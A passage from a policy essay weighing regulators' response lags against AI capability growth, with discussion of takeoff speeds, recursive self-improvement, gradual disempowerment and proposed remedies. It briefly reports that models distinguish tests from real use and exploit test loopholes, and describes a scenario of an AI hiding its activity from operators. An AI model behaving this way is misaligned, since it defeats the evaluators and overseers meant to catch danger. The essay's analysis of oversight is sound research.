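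The faster response was partly luck, because the EU was already negotiating a bill when ChatGPT appeared. Italy and China also had existing powers they could use. But lawmakers in Brussels, California, New York and Illinois also acted on harms they expected, whereas most earlier rules came after the harm had occurred. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", because early rules may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for firm evidence leaves people exposed. The EU's postponed deadlines suggest that passing a law early does not help much if the standards and inspectors aren't ready.

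Whether effective oversight has come sooner than in the earlier cases depends on the harm. It took less than a year for privacy notices in Italy and political content in China, but it is not clear that any government has achieved it for the dangerous abilities of the most advanced models. The AI Office can inspect models and compel changes, but by early December 2026 it had publicly done no more than ask questions, and no American state will require an independent audit before 2028. About three years and eight months have passed since the ChatGPT fault of March 2023, slightly longer than the median lag from first harm to effective oversight in the earlier cases. That comparison is harsh, because a privacy fault gave regulators little warning of models that hack. Less than five months have passed since the incidents of July 2026, which is too little time to call the response slow.

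General-purpose models may also be harder to inspect than older systems. A bank examiner could check a scorecard line by line, but inspectors can't read a general-purpose model that way and have to test how it behaves. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so an inspector with full access could still miss a dangerous ability.

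## Does gradual AI progress leave institutions enough time?

Several leading researchers and companies argue, in some form, that if AI improves step by step, institutions will see problems early and have time to correct them. Part of the hope is that regulators who can't yet properly inspect the most advanced AI models will learn to do so by practising on weaker ones first. How well the argument holds up depends on how quickly AI improves and how long institutions take to correct problems.

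### Who makes the argument

Researchers call the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it a "takeoff". Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that it would probably be slow, because before anyone builds a very powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse version that already transforms the world. By "slow" he meant that the world economy would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Governments would see this coming, but the whole process might last only a few years, and he warned that people could easily fail to use the time unless they prepared in advance.

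OpenAI uses the same idea to explain why it releases its models. *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition to AGI (artificial general intelligence, OpenAI's term for AI that is generally smarter than humans) gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. According to *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company once expected a sudden jump, and at first held back its GPT-2 model as a precaution. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks it can best make the next one safe by learning from how people use the current one, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objected that this approach favours releasing a model unless there is overwhelming evidence of immediate danger.

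Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because companies need time to turn new methods into products and everyone else needs time to adopt them. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes. On this view, institutions could have time to adapt even if the models improved very fast, though the three also say that institutions need serious reform.

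People who expect gradual AI progress do not necessarily expect safety, because gradual progress can still be very fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 blog post, compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but which you wouldn't want to ski down. The post describes researcher Tom Davidson's projection, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. In *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”*, MIRI asks what OpenAI means by "continuous" progress, since forecasters typically use the word for progress that follows the past trend, and a very steep trend would fit that definition.

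### Four assumptions, tested against the cases

For gradual progress to protect people, four things have to be true:

- harm becomes visible while the systems are still fairly weak
- institutions notice the harm and understand it
- they act before it becomes serious or irreversible
- the remedy still fits the technology by the time it arrives.

Outsiders often saw the harm late, after about 21 years for credit scoring and more than 11 for social media feeds in the West. The operators usually knew more. Facebook's staff had linked its recommendations to extremist groups by 2016, and before Robodebt began, government lawyers doubted that it was legal. Iterative deployment has the same weakness, because the company that releases a model is best placed to see what goes wrong and largely decides who else hears about it.

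Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects a much more sudden takeoff, doubts that weaker systems will give much warning. In an exchange with Christiano (2021), he imagined an AI that could hide 95 per cent of its activity from its operators. It would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect to get caught. An AI that could hide everything would have no reason to hold back, so a small gain in ability could produce a large change in behaviour. None of the older cases can test this, because scorecards can't hide their behaviour from their operators. The scenario is less far-fetched than it was in 2021, now that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

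Institutions also misread or ignored warnings they received. In March 1987, after studying a sharp fall in share prices, the SEC's staff decided that computerised trading was not the main cause. They may have been right, but the exchanges still had no circuit breakers when the market crashed seven months later. An Australian tribunal had rejected income averaging about 29 times by May 2017, but the government kept using it for two and a half more years. Yudkowsky gives Covid as another example. In 2021 he complained that rich countries had not rushed to build more vaccine factories and had let drug regulators keep to their usual pace. That is a little harsh, because governments approved the first vaccines within a year of the outbreak, but the visible emergency did not make every institution hurry.

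In almost every case, regulators acted only after serious harm. The exceptions were SyRI, which a Dutch court stopped without requiring proof that it had wrongly accused anyone, and TikTok Lite, where the European Commission stepped in a few weeks after the rewards were introduced. In the other cases, institutions could repair some of the damage afterwards. Stock exchanges cancelled trades and governments refunded debts, but nothing could be done for the children who had died. None of these systems could do damage from which a whole society would never recover, so regulators always got another chance. The cases can't show whether institutions would act in time if they had only one chance.

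Several remedies no longer suited conditions by the time they were needed. As share prices rose, the 1988 circuit breakers began to trip on much smaller percentage falls than the exchanges had intended. The Consolidated Audit Trail received more than ten times as many records as its planners had allowed for. Lenders kept testing scorecards by removing one input at a time after their models had become too complex for this to work well. AI rules that depend on how much computing was used to train a model may already be becoming outdated too.

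### Warning time and response time

Under these assumptions, institutions have enough time only if W, the time from a visible warning to irreversible harm, is longer than L, the time from the same warning to effective oversight. Gradual progress may lengthen W, but it does not by itself shorten L.

Nobody knows W for advanced AI, but the older cases give some idea of L if the first documented harm counts as the warning. The table shows how many of the nine cases with a known lag would have had effective oversight before irreversible harm, for different values of W.

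| Warning time (W) | Oversight in time, out of nine | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | Chinese feeds, but only for content that offended officials |
| 2 years | 2 | Also MiDAS in Michigan |
| 3 years | 4 | Also Dutch childcare benefit and Robodebt |
| 4 years | 5 | Also brokers' order checks in the US |
| 10 years | 5 to 8 | Feeds in the EU, Britain and the US are still open |

Christiano's slow takeoff includes a four-year doubling of the world economy. With four years of warning, oversight would have come in time in just over half of these cases. Davidson's projection runs for about three years, slightly less than the median lag of three years and five months. The sample is small and three of the nine cases concern the same few apps, so these fractions are not reliable estimates of probability.

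The lags would be longer if measured from earlier warnings. Australian government lawyers advised on averaging in late 2014, about five years before the government stopped the practice.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants lawmakers to begin with transparency laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and to write stricter rules once these produce better evidence. This would reduce the risk of passing laws that achieve little and are hard to undo. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objects that he also expects "powerful AI" within one or two years. The objection seems right. With a warning time of two years, only two of the nine histories would have ended well, and California's transparency law alone took almost three years to arrive after ChatGPT's release.

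### How much AI could change during a response

If some measure of what AI can do doubles every d months, and a response takes L months, the measure grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) during the response. If d is 6, it grows by about 14 per cent in 35 days, the time regulators took to respond to the 2010 crash with the first share-trading pauses. During a response that takes four years, it doubles eight times, growing by a factor of 256.

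| Response | Time taken (L) | Doubling every 4 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses in single shares | 35 days | 1.2 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| MiDAS | 1 year 10 months | 45 times | 13 times | 4 times |
| Robodebt | 2 years 11 months | 431 times | 57 times | 8 times |
| Median of the nine histories | 3 years 5 months | 1,218 times | 114 times | 11 times |
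| A four-year response | 4 years | 4,096 times | 256 times | 16 times |

METR's recent estimate of the doubling time for the length of tasks that AI can complete is close to the four-month column. The formula can also show how long a response can take. If a rule would still make sense after a fourfold increase, regulators have two doubling times to respond, or eight months when d is four. Of the regulators in the earlier cases, only China's achieved effective oversight that fast, and only over content.

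The table does not forecast harm. A model that can complete a 256-hour task is not 256 times as dangerous as one that can complete a one-hour task, because the danger depends on what people let the model do, who is using it and what safeguards surround it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the problem as a gap between AI's capability and people's capacity to control it, which widens whenever capability grows faster than control. But they warn that a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate, because the safeguards may have been stronger than necessary. A steady gap may also be unsafe if it was too wide to begin with.

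Growth in computing power is even harder to translate into danger. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, multiplies three yearly trends: hardware gives 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, companies spend 2.5 times as much, and better algorithms make each unit of computing go three times as far. The product is about 11, which the report rounds down to 10, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months. But if each further gain in ability needs exponentially more computing, this tenfold yearly growth would produce only steady progress. Genewein and colleagues think anything between steady and exponential growth in ability is possible.

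AI abilities also take time to spread across tasks and into institutions. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. A benefits agency has to buy a system, connect it to its records and train its staff before the system can hurt anyone, and these steps may take years however good the model is.

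So the right value of d depends on the harm. For job losses or wrongful benefit decisions, it should probably reflect how fast organisations adopt AI. For AI that breaks into computers, it should reflect how fast the models improve, because a single system can do the damage.

### Harm that comes too slowly to notice

Gradual change might itself be the danger. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence over society little by little, without AI ever seizing control in a single event. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises how this would happen in three areas. In the economy, AI would replace workers and then the people who make economic decisions. In culture, it would produce more and more of what people read and watch, possibly in ways that exploit their weaknesses. In politics, it would run an efficient bureaucracy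 that no longer needs much democratic participation. Eventually institutions would stop serving human interests, and by then nobody could reverse the process.

The warning-time condition is hard to apply to gradual progress because there may be no clear date for the warning, since each step might look harmless or even helpful. Credit scoring is a mild precedent. By 2007 it had been in use for so long that the Federal Reserve could not measure how it had changed access to credit. People can lose the ability to identify a system's effects even if no one hides them.

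Jedlička objects that these scenarios leave out social conflict, such as strikes, lawsuits or a political backlash. They include feedback that makes the process worse but none that slows it. The older cases partly support this objection. Robodebt ended because legal aid lawyers went to court, and Michigan's automatic fraud findings ended after claimants and a union sued. But the government had demanded a specific sum of money from each of those claimants. People whose votes or jobs gradually come to matter less would have no comparable demand to challenge, so opposition to gradual disempowerment may form later and have more trouble in court. It would probably still form, because millions of people would notice losing their jobs.

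### Progress that speeds up

The growth formula assumes a constant doubling time. Suppose instead that AI speeds up AI research, so that ability doubles every six months in one year, every three months in the next and every month and a half in the year after that. Ability would then double 14 times in three years, growing by a factor of about 16,000, compared with 64 at the original pace.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when progress could keep accelerating without extra researchers or computing power. In their model, better algorithms help research in two ways. Researchers can build on them directly, and they also make AI systems more capable, which lets those systems find further improvements. The strength of each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1 per cent change in another.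 The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is:

*direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI's capabilities × effect of capabilities on research) > 1*

For example, suppose that 1 per cent better algorithms directly speed up research by 0.4 per cent. They also make AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up research by 0.8 per cent. The total speed-up is 0.4 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.8 per cent. This is less than 1 per cent, so progress would gradually slow unless companies kept adding people or computers. If AI became more useful to researchers, and each 1 per cent gain in capability sped up research by 1.4 per cent instead, the total would be 1.1 per cent and progress would speed up by itself.

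Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration only if each one-point gain on a standard index of AI ability made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the figure has been 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, and is rising. Progress therefore does not yet seem to have reached the threshold, but it might before long. They stress that both the model and the data are very uncertain, and that shortages of computing power, data or human judgement could weaken the feedback from better AI to faster research. AI could also get much better at improving its own algorithms without getting much better at other work.

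Most institutions will not speed up even if research does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, argues that advanced AI would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. In the paper's thought experiment, the events of 1925 to 2025 happen in ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People would think no faster, so it would be as if technology advanced at its ordinary pace but everyone was awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. At ten times the normal speed, a regulator that took three years and five months to respond would fall as far behind as one that takes 34 years today.

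MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and software to speed up most, and fields that rely on slow experiments, such as drug development, to speed up less. Regulators would therefore have more time in some fields than in others, and probably the least in those where AI itself advances.

OpenAI's own forecasts weaken its case for gradual progress. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company expected the transition to happen "pretty quickly in the final stages" even if it started slowly. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) says that within a few years, AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) concedes that if AI develops too fast for society to adapt in the normal way, typical regulation won't be able to do much. It suggests that companies would then have to work closely with the executive branches of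 several governments.

### Reasons to expect a faster response this time

Governments can sometimes use existing law immediately. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) counts more than 500 AI-related regulations, standards and other governance documents at the US federal level alone. Italy blocked ChatGPT ten days after the chatbot leaked users' data. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled them for every customer within hours, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*.

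That response was faster than any in the older cases, including the share-trading pauses of 2010. But a regulator that orders access cut off still has to find out what is wrong with the model and how to fix it, and governments will hesitate to give such an order once hospitals and banks depend on the model. Existing law worked slowly against Robodebt, and one existing law, Section 230, mostly hindered people who wanted to sue over feeds.

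AI also gets far more attention than credit scorecards did in 1958, but the attention comes in bursts. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) writes that safety concerns seem to have taken over the AI debate at least once a year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause on large AI experiments. A burst can be enough to get a law or an emergency order. Building an inspectorate takes years of less exciting work that has to continue after interest fades, as work on the Consolidated Audit Trail did after the flash crash.

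Regulators could use AI themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend developing AI tools for collective decision-making now and removing the bureaucratic obstacles to using them in government. AI would probably have helped in some of the older cases. It could have searched trading records for Sarao's fake orders, which the authorities missed for years, or worked through the Dutch benefits office's backlog of objections. It would have helped less where officials withheld documents, as they did from the Australian Ombudsman, or where a company appealed. Some delays exist to give people a chance to be heard. American drug regulators must announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, which may be why one key meeting on a Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results.

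Another reply is that a slow response may be good, because early rules can be wrong. Rinehart compares waiting to a real option in finance, which is the right but not the obligation to invest later. A regulator that waits can still act once it knows more.

Suppose a new technology has a 50 per cent chance of being dangerous, and if it is, it will do $100 million of irreversible damage in four years unless a rule is working by then. The rule costs $40 million. Acting now prevents $50 million of damage on average, for a net gain of $10 million. Waiting a year looks much better, because the regulator would find out whether the technology is dangerous and pay for the rule only if it is, which raises the expected net gain to half of $60 million, or $30 million.

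But this assumes that the rule works within three years of the decision. If it takes three years and five months, the median in the older cases, the regulator that acted now finishes seven months early, while the one that waited finishes five months late and prevents nothing. Waiting is valuable only to a regulator that can act quickly afterwards, and most of the regulators in these cases could not. Rinehart's argument therefore supports postponing costly restrictions more than it supports postponing hiring inspectors and collecting data, which a regulator needs to do to act quickly later. Rinehart partly agrees, writing that detection matters more than prevention if the worry is existential risk.

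### Ways to shorten the delay

Standing supervision, which means examining companies routinely without waiting for a complaint, has support from people who disagree about much else. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor et al. (2025) endorse transparency, independent audits and more government capacity to track AI. (*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years.) Supervision got American lenders to test their scorecards but was less effective at getting them to choose fairer ones, partly because the examiners' guidance was unclear. An AI supervisor would need access, clear standards and more staff than the 36 people who evaluated models for the EU when its enforcement powers began.

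**Incident reporting** would help shorten the long wait before outsiders learn of harm. Reports are useful only if someone reads them and can check them. Nobody at Knight Capital acted on the 97 automatic emails about its error, and the Dutch tax authority misled the data protection authority for almost two years. A duty to report should therefore come with a power to inspect. Publishing the reports would let other people spot patterns, as lawyers might have done with Robodebt had they been able to read the tribunal's decisions.

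Companies could also report how much AI is speeding up their own research. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that AI companies could safely publish, including how quickly their algorithms improve, how they divide their research spending and what share of technical advances AI produces. Reporting these figures seems less burdensome than most of the alternatives, and it would show whether regulators can still assume a steady doubling time.

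Preset triggers let institutions decide how to respond before a crisis begins. In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson proposes that AI laboratories watch for signs that AI is accelerating AI progress, for instance by testing whether it can complete hard research tasks without help, and have protections such as outside oversight and better security in place by the time those signs appear. Circuit breakers are the best precedent. In 2010, an automatic five-second trading pause in Chicago gave buyers enough time to return, without any official having to understand the crash first.

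The precedent also shows how triggers fail. The market-wide breakers did not trip that day because the fall was slightly too small, and the price bands that came later halted trading in 2015 in funds that had little wrong with them. Share prices are also easy to measure, whereas an AI trigger would depend on tests that a model may recognise as tests, and on a company admitting that its model had passed them. Regulators would have to check the thresholds often and keep the power to act when none has been crossed.

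**Adaptive speed limits** would restrict how much a company can scale up a technology in a given period. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) starts from the fact that people learn about a technology both by doing, which is risky if scaling up is irreversible, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. In its model, a company may know more than the regulator, and may care less about the harm or gain more from success. The regulator sets the limit at the speed it would choose if it were scaling the technology itself, given what it knows, and the company can always go slower. The regulator raises the limit when the news is good and leaves it unchanged when the news is bad.

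Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy does better in the worst case. If the company knows nothing extra, the outcome at best matches what the regulator would have achieved by making the decisions itself. If the company has private reasons to be careful and goes slower, society does at least as well. The regulator therefore never needs to find out exactly what the company knows. This is a large advantage, because operators in the older cases often knew more than the authorities.

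Because growth during a response depends only on L divided by d, doubling the doubling time has the same effect as halving the regulator's delay. With the median lag, lengthening the doubling time from six months to 12 would reduce growth from a factor of 114 to a factor of 11. Slowing progress this much may be easier than making courts and legislatures twice as fast. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing down can provide valuable time, but warn against preserving the status quo for its own sake. The extra time also has to be used well. The EU postponed its rules on credit scoring by 16 months partly because member states had been late in setting up their authorities, and the delay will have achieved little if they are late again.

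The nearest precedent for an adaptive limit is the moving price band on American shares, which mostly worked but needed fixes after 2015. A limit on AI would be harder to enforce because several companies and countries are competing, and some would have good reason to hide what they were doing. The model has only one company, and the regulator can see how far it has scaled the technology. Altman and Pachocki want an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when necessary, but no international organisation has that power today.

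Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that the adaptive limit is the only one of these worst-case policies that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later. But they assume that the regulator's aims never change. The effects test in American lending ended when new leaders took over the agency, and a speed limit on AI could end the same way.
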